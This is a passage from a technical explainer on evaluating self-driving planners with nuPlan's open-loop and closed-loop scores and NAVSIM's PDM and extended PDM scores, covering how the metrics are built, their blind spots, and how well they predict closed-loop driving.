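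The results for the later starting times also fit the scoring rules. The OLS compares positions at whole seconds, so it makes no difference whether the correction starts after 2 or 2.5 seconds. If it starts after 3 seconds, the position at 3 seconds stays uncorrected. More plans then probably exceed the 6-metre limit at that point, which would explain the drop from 84 to 72.

This correction very likely decided the competition. On Val14, PDM-Closed averages 76 over the three scores and PDM-Hybrid averages 90. An average of 76 in the competition would have been well behind the fourth-placed team's 83. Dauner and colleagues state that the hybrid does not drive any better than PDM-Closed, and they conclude that good planning does not require accurate long-range prediction of the human driver.

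Their entry contained an early version of the correction, which came from a modified GC-PGP. The original planner samples many possible trajectories, groups them and returns the centre of the highest-ranked group. Dauner and colleagues returned the average of all the samples instead. This raised the OLS of GC-PGP on its own from 83 to 84, but lowered its CLS-NR from 59 to 50 and its CLS-R from 55 to 49.

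A planner that predicts the human driver's path can limit its error by averaging the paths the driver might have taken. If the driver might have passed an obstacle on the left or on the right, a path down the middle is never very far from the one the driver took, but it hits the obstacle.

### Earlier evidence from CARLA

Researchers knew before nuPlan that prediction errors are a poor measure of how well a model drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a car from camera images in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated towns. At several stages of training, they measured each network's steering error on recorded driving and the share of 25 trips it completed when it steered the car itself. To exclude very poor networks, they analysed only the half with the lowest steering errors.

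In a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error during a single turn can cause a crash but hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

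Codevilla and colleagues also found two ways to make the prediction test more informative. The first was to add images from two cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, which raised the correlation to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course, so the result supports the explanation that small errors compound. The second was to measure errors differently. The correlation was 0.61 with absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than squared error does, and 0.65 with a measure of whether the network steered left, right or straight on.

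Their results, which come from simulated streets and networks that controlled only the steering, therefore show a weak positive relationship, whereas Dauner and colleagues found a negative one. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) revisited the question and noted that few researchers had studied it beyond simple settings.

### Scene-blind planners on nuScenes

nuScenes is a dataset of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. Many researchers use it to test planners that work directly from camera images. The usual measures are the L2 error, which is the distance in metres between the plan and the human's path over the next three seconds, and a collision rate, which comes from laying the plan over the recorded traffic.

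In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner from a small network that takes 21 numbers describing the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. It receives no images, lidar data or map. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, the best camera-based planner in their comparison.

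The command helped the network somewhat, because it is usually derived from where the human actually went during the next three seconds. But even without the command, the error was only 0.35 metres. The scene-blind planner had a higher collision rate than VAD-Base, 0.19% against 0.14%, but that is a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test cases. The collision check was also crude. It divided the scene into half-metre squares and so counted about 2% of the human driver's own trajectories as collisions. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an impractical toy and present it only as evidence against the test.

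In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows a car driving straight ahead, where keeping the present speed and direction is usually right. A rule that does this had an L2 error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner, when UniAD received no information about the car's motion.

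They then fed blank images to VAD, which also receives data on the car's motion. VAD could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly got worse. When they changed the speed input to 100 m/s, the plans became absurd.

Li and colleagues showed the weakness of planning without seeing the scene by counting how often planned trajectories crossed the edge of the road. Their own scene-blind planner did so in 2.93% of cases and UniAD, given the car's motion, in 1.59%, although the scene-blind planner had the lower L2 error (0.35 metres against 0.46). Look found a similar result with textbook methods. The best textbook planner had an L2 error of 0.43 metres, compared with 0.35 metres for learned planners that receive the car's motion. But it collided in only 0.14% of cases, compared with 0.53% for UniAD's planner.

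On nuPlan, a planner needs some knowledge of the scene to get a high OLS. PDM-Open scored about 70 with only the car's own motion, and 85 or more once it received the centreline. Over eight seconds the road often bends, so continuing straight ahead no longer works. But adding the centreline was enough, and information about other road users made no difference to the top score.

### Predicting the other road users

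Many self-driving systems also contain a predictor, which forecasts where surrounding vehicles and pedestrians will go so that the planner can avoid them. Developers usually rank predictors in open loop, by the distance between the forecast and actual positions. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more accurate predictor leads to better driving.

They chose 50 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were due to reach the same place within three seconds of each other. In each scene they combined several predictors with two planners. The simpler planner uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. The contingency planner prepares for several forecasts and delays its decision until it is clear which one is coming true. The other road users moved as they had in the recording.

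| Predictor | Forecast error (m) | CLS-NR, simpler planner | CLS-NR, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future (perfect forecast) | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple motion formulas | 3.89 / 2.23 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The forecast error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of up to six forecasts. The simple formulas have two values because each planner used a different version.

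Wayformer was the most accurate learned predictor, but the contingency planner drove best with MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than the full MTR. With the simpler planner, assuming that everyone keeps their present speed and heading did as well overall as using MTR, although it led to collisions in 18% of the scenes, compared with 12% for MTR. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. The contingency planner with forecasts from simple formulas scored slightly higher than the simpler planner with perfect forecasts.

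Bouzidi and colleagues attribute part of this to how consistent the forecasts are over time. Autobot's forecasts changed much more from one moment to the next than those of the other learned predictors, and the simpler planner kept changing its plan in response, which made the ride jerky. Standard prediction tests don't measure this consistency because they evaluate only a single forecast per scene.

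The study used only 50 scenes, so each collision counts for 2 percentage points. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini had one collision and the full MTR had four, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy does matter up to a point, since perfect forecasts gave the highest score with both planners and the crude formulas gave the lowest with the contingency planner. But the study does not support the assumption behind many leaderboards that a few centimetres less error makes a car drive better.

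### How general is the negative correlation?

Dauner and colleagues' negative correlation is based on only six planners of two kinds. The rule-based planners drove well although they were not designed to match the human driver, while most of the imitation planners matched the human but drove badly. Adding PDM-Hybrid to the comparison weakens the rank correlation from −0.89 to −0.47.

Among newer learned planners it is positive. *CarPLAN* lists both scores on Val14 for eight of them, without any later correction by rules:

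| Planner | OLS | CLS-NR |
|---|---|---|
| CarPLAN | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| PLUTO | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| PlanTF | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| RaSc | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| PDM-Open | 85.9 | 50.2 |
| Urban Driver | 84.2 | 68.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.2 | 89.9 |
| GameFormer | 70.3 | 13.3 |

The rank correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores here is 0.60, and it would be 0.93 without Diffusion Planner. The older finding that imitation planners drive badly also holds less well now. CarPLAN scores within about 1.5 points of PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic, though it is still more than 7 points behind in reactive traffic. Still, an individual planner's OLS is a poor predictor of its closed-loop score. PDM-Open scores 10 points higher than Diffusion Planner in open loop but 40 points lower in closed loop.

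The negative correlation also depends on one simulator and one definition of the OLS. With a more lenient rule for misses, IDM might have scored better. The weaker claim that distance from the human's path is an unreliable measure of driving quality has much broader support. Besides the results from CARLA and nuScenes, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that earlier work found no reliable correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving scores. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests on 28 kinds of safety-critical events, in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned planners in 62%. Better open-loop scores did not reliably come with better closed-loop driving in those tests.

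Dauner and colleagues still see some value in open-loop evaluation, but they advise against using it as the main indicator of planning quality. They think that measuring how well a planner predicts the human driver could help to assess how human-like and understandable the planner is. They propose grading only about the first two seconds of the prediction, which is the part the controller uses. PDM-Hybrid's correction would not improve its score under this measure. The team sees other uses for eight-second predictions, such as setting goals for simulated traffic.

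*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated a trained PlanTF model with further nuPlan recordings in 12 separate runs. Six of the updated models had a lower average displacement error, an open-loop measure, than the original. All 12 had lower closed-loop scores, although many of the individual differences were within the margin of error for a test of 56 scenarios. A developer who released every update with a lower displacement error would have released six models that probably drove worse than the original.

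Yet the displacement error ranked the 12 models in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the changes in the two scores. It also exposed severe failures. Diffusion Planner collapsed in four runs, and its error rose from about 3 metres to between 8 and 11. The team therefore recommends open-loop tests as an easy way to detect such collapses, and closed-loop tests for deciding whether an update is an improvement.

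## What is the PDM score, and why was it introduced?

The PDM score (PDMS) is a grade between 0 and 1 for a single planned trajectory. To compute it, software simulates four seconds of driving along the plan and applies checks much like those in nuPlan's closed-loop score. Dauner and colleagues wrote the first version in 2023 as part of their planner PDM-Closed, which used it to choose between possible trajectories. PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, the team's name for its family of planners. In 2024 a larger team that included the same researchers made the score the metric for NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that work from camera and lidar data.

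### How PDM-Closed uses the score

PDM-Closed builds on the IDM planner, which follows the middle of its lane and sets its speed with a car-following formula. IDM considers only one way to drive. PDM-Closed considers fifteen, simulates them all and takes the best, an idea that Dauner (2023), in the master's thesis *Vehicle Motion Planning using Data-Driven Simulation*, traces to a control method called model predictive control. Every tenth of a second, the planner goes through these steps:

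1. It searches the map for the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and joins their centrelines into one path.
2. It forecasts the traffic by assuming that all road users keep their present speed and heading. To save time, it considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 static objects. Red lights on the route count as stationary obstacles.
3. It generates 15 trajectories, called proposals, by combining three paths with five target speeds. The paths are the centreline and two lines one metre to its left and right. The speeds are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit. On each path, the IDM formula makes the car brake for whatever is ahead.
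4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds with a faster version of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, which shows how the car would actually move.
5. It scores the simulated movements.
6. It returns the proposal with the highest score, extended to the eight seconds that nuPlan requires.

The IDM settings also differ from the baseline's. The maximum acceleration is 1.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², and the exponent $\delta$ is 10 instead of 4. As a result, a car at 90% of its target speed on a clear road still accelerates at about 1 m/s², compared with 0.3 m/s² for the baseline.

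The scoring in step 5 takes a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision and comfort, with nuPlan's weights of 5, 5 and 2, and multiplies it by three penalty factors from the CLS for at-fault collisions, the drivable area and the driving direction. Progress is relative to the proposal that gets furthest without a violation. Dauner and colleagues left out the speed limit because the proposals already obey it. They also left out the penalty for making too little progress because it depends on how far the human drove, which is unavailable while the planner is driving.

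Suppose the speed limit is 10 m/s and a parked van sticks out into the right side of the lane. On the centreline, the formula treats the van as the vehicle ahead, so the car slows down and covers 20 metres in four seconds. One metre to the left, the path is clear and the car covers 40 metres. If neither proposal involves a violation, the centreline proposal scores 0.79 and the left one scores 1, so PDM-Closed moves left. If the left path led to an at-fault collision with an oncoming car, that proposal would score zero and PDM-Closed would slow down behind the van. PDM-Closed could not overtake in the next lane, because no proposal goes more than a metre from the centreline.

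A 15-second scenario has 150 rounds of planning and therefore 2,250 of these four-second simulations. nuPlan allows one second per round, so the team had to rewrite the closed-loop checks to run quickly on all proposals at once. That fast code later made the score practical for a benchmark.

PDM-Closed also has an emergency brake. If even the best proposal leads to an at-fault collision within two seconds, the planner discards it and brakes as hard as possible. Dauner explains that this leaves the car stationary at the moment of impact, for example when a replayed vehicle drives into it. nuPlan never counts a collision as at-fault when the ego vehicle is stationary, so the brake can turn a scenario score of zero into a good one, although braking before a likely crash also makes sense on a real road.

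PDM-Closed therefore chose each movement using a close copy of the measure nuPlan graded it on. This probably contributed to its high closed-loop scores, although the planner had to rely on its own forecasts of the traffic, while nuPlan graded it on what the traffic then did.

### Why camera-based planners needed a new measure

nuPlan's closed loop supplies planners with a finished map and a list of tracked objects. Many newer planners are end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns camera images, and sometimes lidar data, into a trajectory. To let such a planner drive in simulation, the simulator has to show it what its cameras would see from wherever it goes. A recording contains only the view from the human driver's path. Once the car is a metre further left, none of the recorded images is right any more.

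nuPlan cannot generate the missing images. According to Dauner, it provides the original sensor recordings for only about 10% of its data, and it does not simulate sensors in closed loop. CARLA does, but its computer graphics look quite different from real streets. Other tools alter real recordings to show a new viewpoint. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes their image quality as subpar and calls efficient simulation of sensors from recorded data an open problem.

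Developers of camera-based planners therefore mostly used displacement errors on nuScenes. But these measures can reward unsafe imitation, and even planners that could not see the scene did well on them. Research groups also calculated measures with the same name in different ways. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lists differences in how they averaged over time, which objects and frames they left out, and how finely they divided the scene when checking for collisions.

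NAVSIM is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real sensor data up to a given moment and returns one trajectory for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along that trajectory without running the planner again, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Because the planner needs no further images, the simulator doesn't have to generate any. The car still moves through the scene, so the software can check whether it collides with anything or leaves the road, and how much progress it makes.

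Under this arrangement, the planner cannot correct its errors or respond to anything that happens during the four seconds, and the traffic cannot respond to the car. The NAVSIM team acknowledges that a planner can therefore have a high PDMS and a low CLS, and recommends closed-loop tests in CARLA as a complement. The team chose four seconds because PDM-Closed had driven well with that horizon.

NAVSIM is thus a form of open-loop evaluation, even though it includes a simulation. Papers often blur the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. For example, *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents its NAVSIM results as "closed-loop metrics".

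The benchmark uses OpenScene, a smaller edition of nuPlan with 120 hours of driving at two frames per second. Planners may use eight cameras, lidar, the car's speed and acceleration, and up to three earlier frames, but no map. They also receive a command to go left, right or straight on. This command comes from the map, whereas on nuScenes it comes from the path that the human went on to drive. The command is "left" or "right" if the point 20 metres ahead on the route is more than 2 metres to that side.

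### A faster version of the CLS

The PDM score replaced displacement errors, but only for planners that nuPlan could not run in closed loop. *NAVSIM* describes it as "an efficient reimplementation of the nuPlan closed-loop score metric", so it is not an independent safety check on that score.

If a planner does well on both the PDMS and the CLS, the second result therefore adds little evidence that it is safe. For example, both scores use nearly the same definition of an at-fault collision, so a crash that is wrongly left out of one will usually be left out of the other. The NAVSIM team acknowledges that the PDMS inherits weaknesses of the CLS, including the lack of checks for stop signs and red lights. The team and others have since tested the separate question of whether the PDMS predicts the CLS.

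### The formula

The PDMS has two penalty factors and an average of three measures:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | no at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 after hitting one static object; otherwise 1 |
| DAC | drivable area compliance | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
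| EP | ego progress | distance along the route as a share of PDM-Closed's distance, at most 1 |
| TTC | time-to-collision | 1 if it stays above 0.9 s throughout, otherwise 0 |
| C | comfort | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within nuPlan's limits, otherwise 0 |

The software scores each scene and takes the mean. The weights come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan competition. The NAVSIM team found that the top three entries in its 2024 competition would have kept their places with equal weights.

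The main differences from the CLS are:

| | CLS | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | a new plan every 0.1 s | one plan, never updated |
| Duration | up to 15 s | 4 s |
| Other road users | replayed or reactive | replayed |
| Penalty factors | collisions, drivable area, driving direction, making progress | collisions, drivable area |
| Averaged measures | TTC, progress, speed limit, comfort | TTC, progress, comfort |
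| Reference for progress | the human driver | PDM-Closed |

Dauner and colleagues implemented checks on driving direction and the speed limit for NAVSIM, but left them out because of technical problems or because they made little difference. They also tried a check for red lights, but errors in nuPlan's inferred light states meant that it often recorded violations for human drivers who had not run a red light. After the 2024 competition, version 1.1 of the benchmark recorded driving direction again, but did not count it in the score. A later version of the score, the EPDMS, counts both driving direction and red lights.

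The PDMS omits the speed-limit measure, so it doesn't penalize speeding. But a planner gains little by speeding, because PDM-Closed keeps to the speed limit and a planner that gets further than PDM-Closed receives no more than full marks for progress.

The time-to-collision check also differs. For the CLS, the software projects both the ego vehicle and the other road users forward at constant speed. The description of the PDMS mentions projecting only the ego vehicle. In the Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, which describes an EPDMS adapted for the open-source driving software Autoware, the other road users follow their recorded paths during this check. If NAVSIM does the same, its check can detect danger from a car that is about to brake, which a constant-speed projection would miss. However, NAVSIM's check is coarser, because it looks ahead in steps of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1.

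### Some example scores

The following scores are calculations from the formula for invented plans. All of them except the last cover 80% of PDM-Closed's distance.

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Brakes too hard once | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Comes too close to another car | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
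| Hits a traffic cone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| One corner leaves the road | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 |

A near miss lowers the PDMS by 42 points out of 100, compared with 31 for the CLS, because the PDMS averages fewer measures. Clipping the kerb with one corner of the car reduces the score to zero, while hitting a cone leaves a quarter of the points.

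The car that never moves scores higher than the one that makes normal progress but has a near miss. The CLS would normally give the stationary car zero, because it would cover less than 20% of the human's distance. PDM-Closed could not use that rule because it had no recording of the human's drive. NAVSIM has the recording, so its score could have included the rule.

A stationary car's score of 0.583 depends on some special cases. The car is not at fault if something hits it, and in the Autoware Foundation's version, the time-to-collision check also skips it. Progress counts as 1 if the reference distance is 5 metres or less, which makes sense at a red light or in a traffic jam. In that case, a car that never moves would get a perfect score. It gets 0.583 only if PDM-Closed found a way to drive more than 5 metres.

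The example also assumes the car is stationary from the start. Suppose instead that it brakes to a halt from 10 m/s for no reason, on a clear road where PDM-Closed would cover 40 metres. If it brakes at a steady 3 m/s², it covers about 17 metres and scores 0.76. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it covers 8 metres, breaks the comfort limit and scores 0.50. Neither score would change if a replayed car then ran into it from behind.

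### Removing the easy scenes

Most driving is uneventful. On the unfiltered recordings, a baseline that keeps the car's current speed and heading has a PDMS of 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. A benchmark made of such scenes would barely distinguish a good planner from one that ignores its surroundings.

NAVSIM therefore used the PDM score to select scenes. It removed every scene in which the constant-velocity baseline scored more than 0.8, mostly scenes where the car was stationary or driving fast straight ahead, and every scene in which the human driver scored less than 0.8. On the remaining scenes, the baseline's score fell to 22% and the human's rose to 95%. This left about 103,000 samples for training (navtrain) and 12,000 for testing (navtest).

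Dauner and colleagues explain that the human's low scores often came from labelling errors or from the slightly oversized rectangle representing the car. In other scenes, the human may really have driven too close to someone. Before filtering, about 2% of the human trajectories failed the time-to-collision check. The filter removes scenes where the human scored low, whatever the cause, so the benchmark may lack some situations that were actually dangerous.

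The filtering also makes the human driver look nearly flawless. A trajectory with an at-fault collision, a corner off the road or a time-to-collision violation scores at most 0.583, so the filtering removes every scene where the human's trajectory has one of these faults. A trajectory with only a comfort violation can score up to 0.833, so a few scenes with comfort violations remain.

### The first results on navtest

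The NAVSIM team published these results in 2024, with all values out of 100:

| Planner | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 68.0 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 100 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Ego Status MLP (scene-blind) | 93.0 | 77.3 | 83.6 | 100 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| UniAD (cameras) | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 100 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Latent TransFuser (front cameras) | 97.4 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 100 | 79.0 | 83.8 |
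| TransFuser (front cameras and lidar) | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 100 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| PARA-Drive (cameras) | 97.9 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The scene-blind baseline is a small network that receives only the car's speed, its acceleration and the direction command. It scored 65.6, about 18 points below the planners with sensors, and left the drivable area in 23% of the scenes. The new benchmark was clearly better than nuScenes at separating a blind planner from planners with sensors, although 65.6 is still a high score for a blind planner.

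The scores of the four planners that use sensors are too close to rank them. Three training runs of TransFuser from different random starting points scored between 83.3 and 84.4. TransFuser was trained on one graphics processor for a day, while PARA-Drive needed 80 for about three days.

A view of the rear didn't help much either. UniAD and PARA-Drive use cameras all around the car, but Latent TransFuser did about as well with a forward view of roughly 140 degrees. Widening TransFuser's view to 240 degrees raised its score by only 0.1. The team suspects this is because of the at-fault rule, under which a planner loses no points when another vehicle hits it from behind.

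UniAD normally adjusts its finished plan to avoid places where it expects other road users to be. Dauner and colleagues switched this step off because it lowered the PDMS from 83.4 to 75.2. With the adjustment, the car left the road more often, made less progress and even had more at-fault collisions.

The human driver lost almost all of the missing 5 points for covering only 87.5% of PDM-Closed's distance, not for unsafe driving. The human lost almost nothing on the other four measures. *NAVSIM* describes PDM-Closed's distance as an approximate upper bound on safe progress. Even a planner that imitated human drivers perfectly would therefore lose points for progress.

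Scores have risen since 2024. The winner of the first NAVSIM competition that year already reached 92.7 on a separate, private set of scenes by learning to predict the parts of the score. On navtest, Li and colleagues report 92.8 for FlowR2A, 2 points below the human driver. FlowR2A makes more progress than the human did (90.1 against 87.5) but loses points on the safety checks. It scores 98.8 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which means it caused a collision in at least 1.2% of these four-second scenes.

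## How well do PDM scores predict closed-loop results?

PDM scores are good at separating planners that drive well in simulation from those that drive badly, and much better than displacement errors or nuPlan's open-loop score. They are less reliable for ranking planners with similar scores. Two studies compare PDM scores with nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS). nuPlan cannot run camera-based planners in closed loop, so the evidence about those planners comes from two other simulators, CARLA and HUGSIM.

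### The PDMS and nuPlan's closed loop

*NAVSIM* ran 151 planners through both kinds of test on 396 scenes, filtered in the same way as the benchmark's own test scenes.

Of the 37 rule-based planners, 10 kept their speed or acceleration constant, 15 were versions of IDM and 12 were versions of PDM-Closed. The 114 learned planners were all versions of Urban Driver or PlanCNN. The team created 19 designs by varying the network size, training length and inputs, and trained each design on six datasets.

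The PDMS tracked the CLS more closely than the open-loop score (OLS) did, in both rank correlation and linear correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The team also analysed each of the five types of planner separately, because mixing types can produce a high correlation. For example, if all versions of PDM-Closed score high on both measures and all constant-speed planners score low on both, the overall correlation is high even if the PDMS does not distinguish one version of PDM-Closed from another. Within every type, the PDMS correlated positively with the CLS, and more strongly than the OLS did.

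The team also changed the settings of the two tests one at a time:

| Change | Correlation between PDMS and CLS |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop drives of 4 s instead of 15 s | rises |
| 2 new plans per second instead of 10 | rises |
| PDMS simulation lengthened in steps from 2 s to 8 s | rises |
| Reactive traffic instead of replayed traffic | hardly changes |

The first two changes make the closed-loop test more like the PDMS test, in which the planner plans once and drives for four seconds. The PDMS therefore predicts performance over the next few seconds better than over a longer drive where the planner keeps correcting its course, as in real driving. The team expects that planning less often also keeps errors from accumulating and makes the simulated controller more stable.

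The third result suggests that the benchmark's four-second horizon leaves out useful information, although planning eight seconds ahead is hard when traffic is unpredictable. The reactive cars in the fourth result follow the simple IDM formula, so that result offers little reassurance about traffic that behaves more like human drivers.

The sample of 151 planners also has limited variety. All the learned planners use one of two network designs, and none of them uses cameras, although NAVSIM was built to rank planners that do.

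### The extended score in NAVSIM v2

The PDMS starts every test from a place where a human had driven, so it cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second round of tests for this purpose and released the result as NAVSIM v2. They also replaced the PDMS with the extended PDM score (EPDMS), whose formula comes largely from earlier work on a planner called Hydra-MDP++:

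$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

At-fault collisions (NC), the drivable area (DAC), ego progress (EP) and time-to-collision (TTC) carry over from the PDMS. The other terms are:

| Term | Role | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| DDC | penalty factor of 0, 0.5 or 1 | driving against the traffic |
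| TLC | penalty factor of 0 or 1 | red lights |
| LK | average, weight 2 | keeping near the centre of the lane |
| HC | average, weight 2 | comfort, including the car's motion just before the plan starts |
| EC | average, weight 2 | comfort across successive plans, which should not differ abruptly |

NAVSIM v2 uses reactive traffic of the same kind as nuPlan's CLS-R.

The EPDMS also exempts a planner from penalties for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. For example, a human driver may cross briefly into the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck. Without the exemption, a planner that sensibly did the same would lose half or all of its score. The exemption also cancels violations caused only by labelling errors.

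However, the exemption applies to a whole measure, not to a particular incident. If the human driver came too close to one car, a planner that comes much too close to a different car in the same scene still gets full marks for time-to-collision. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption may hide important failures, because human driving is not always safe.

### The second stage

In the second stage, the planner continues from positions near the one its first plan led to. The cameras never recorded the view from those positions, so the team rendered it with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique uses recorded images to reconstruct a scene as soft, coloured blobs, which software can draw from a new viewpoint.

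Rendering is too slow to do during a test, as the reconstruction alone takes one to two hours per scene. The team therefore rendered the images in advance, without knowing where any particular planner would go. They laid out a grid of start points around the human driver's position after four seconds. Sideways, the points are half a metre apart and extend up to 2 metres on each side. Along the road, they are 5 metres apart and cover the distances the car could reach by braking or accelerating at up to 4 m/s².

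Each start point also needs a heading and a recent past, which the team took from similar human trajectories. They removed start points where the car would already be breaking one of the penalty rules. The public test set, navhard, has 450 real scenes and 5,462 rendered ones, or about 12 rendered start points per real scene.

A planner first plans from the real images and receives a score $s_1$ for the resulting four seconds. It then plans from each of the rendered start points and receives a score $s_{2,i}$ for each. The final score gives most weight to the start points closest to where the first plan ended:

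$$s = s_1 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$d_i$ is the distance between start point $i$ and the end of the first plan, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. At this setting, the weight falls quickly with distance, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. Suppose the car ends its first four seconds level with a row of start points and 0.1 metres to the left of one of them. If distances are in metres, that point gets 60% of the weight. The next point to the left, 0.4 metres from the car, gets 28%, and the next point to the right gets 10%.

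If the planner drives off the road from the left neighbour but scores 0.9 in the first stage and from every other start point, its second-stage score is 0.65 and its final score is 0.58. A planner therefore loses points for a mistake it would make if it were slightly off course. Failures from distant start points barely lower the score, because the planner is unlikely to end up there.

The grid is coarse along the road. A car that stops 2 metres short of the nearest row still gets its whole second-stage score from that row, because the formula divides by the sum of the weights.

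### How much the second stage improves the prediction

Cao and colleagues compared this score with the CLS for 83 planners, 37 of them rule-based and 46 learned. They used 244 real scenes and 4,164 start points. Each closed-loop drive lasted eight seconds, the same as two four-second stages. The linear correlation was 0.89 with both stages and 0.83 with one. Extending a single stage from four seconds to eight did not raise the correlation, so the second stage seems to help because the planner has to plan again from a new position, not because the simulation is longer. The OLS and the average displacement error had almost no correlation with the CLS.

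The difference between 0.83 and 0.89 is moderate in practice. If the planners' closed-loop scores had a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, predictions based on one stage would typically be off by about 11 points, and predictions based on both stages by about 9. Either is accurate enough to identify a poor planner, but not to choose between two planners that differ by 3 points.

The method takes little compute once the images exist. On navhard, the planner makes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop drive. With a quarter of the start points, the correlation was still above 0.85.

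The correlation of 0.89 may be somewhat optimistic for the published leaderboard. Cao and colleagues tried several values of $\sigma^2$ and several ways of combining the stages, and their final choices were among those that correlated best with the CLS for these same planners. The correlation might be lower for a new group of planners.

The comparison also leaves out three terms (red lights, lane keeping and extended comfort) because nuPlan doesn't support them in closed loop. These terms noticeably affect leaderboard scores. In the first stage on navhard, planners' extended comfort ranges from 28% to 79%, which alone can change the weighted average by 6 points. No one has shown that the full EPDMS predicts closed-loop driving as well as the reduced version did.

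The planners in the comparison received maps and object lists, so the correlation doesn't test the rendered images. To test those, the team used Latent TransFuser (LTF), a camera-based planner. Its EPDMS was 62.3 on real first-stage images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same viewpoints, and 44.2 from the shifted start points. Rendering therefore lowered the score by about 1 point and the unfamiliar positions lowered it by about 17, which suggests that the second stage mainly tests driving rather than the planner's tolerance for imperfect images.

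Papers also use the name EPDMS for a score computed on the older navtest scenes without a second stage. Cao and colleagues discourage this practice, and the correlation of 0.89 supports only the two-stage version. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a navtest EPDMS of 90.1 for its camera-based planner, whereas the best score on navhard in March 2026 was 56.6. The same planner scores 86.7 on navtest with the original evaluation code, which did not apply the exemption for human violations.

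### Agreement that comes from the formula

Some of the agreement between PDM scores and the CLS is built in, because the PDMS is a faster version of the CLS. The measures that the PDMS averages carry 12/16 of the weight in the CLS average. The reduced EPDMS is even closer to the CLS, because it contains every part of it except the speed limit and the minimum-progress rule.

These studies therefore measure how much information a shorter and simpler simulation loses. This was worth measuring because a planner that never corrects its course could have behaved very differently from one that does. But even if the two scores correlated perfectly, they could still share a mistake, such as a wrongly excused collision.

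Similarly, the OLS predicted the CLS poorly partly because it measures something different, resemblance to a human driver. A closed-loop version of the OLS would still measure that resemblance, so it might also predict the CLS poorly.

### Eight methods on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

CARLA provides a more independent test. Bench2Drive uses this simulator to test camera-based planners on 220 short routes with 44 kinds of traffic situation. The planner drives in closed loop among reactive traffic, and its main result is the Driving Score:

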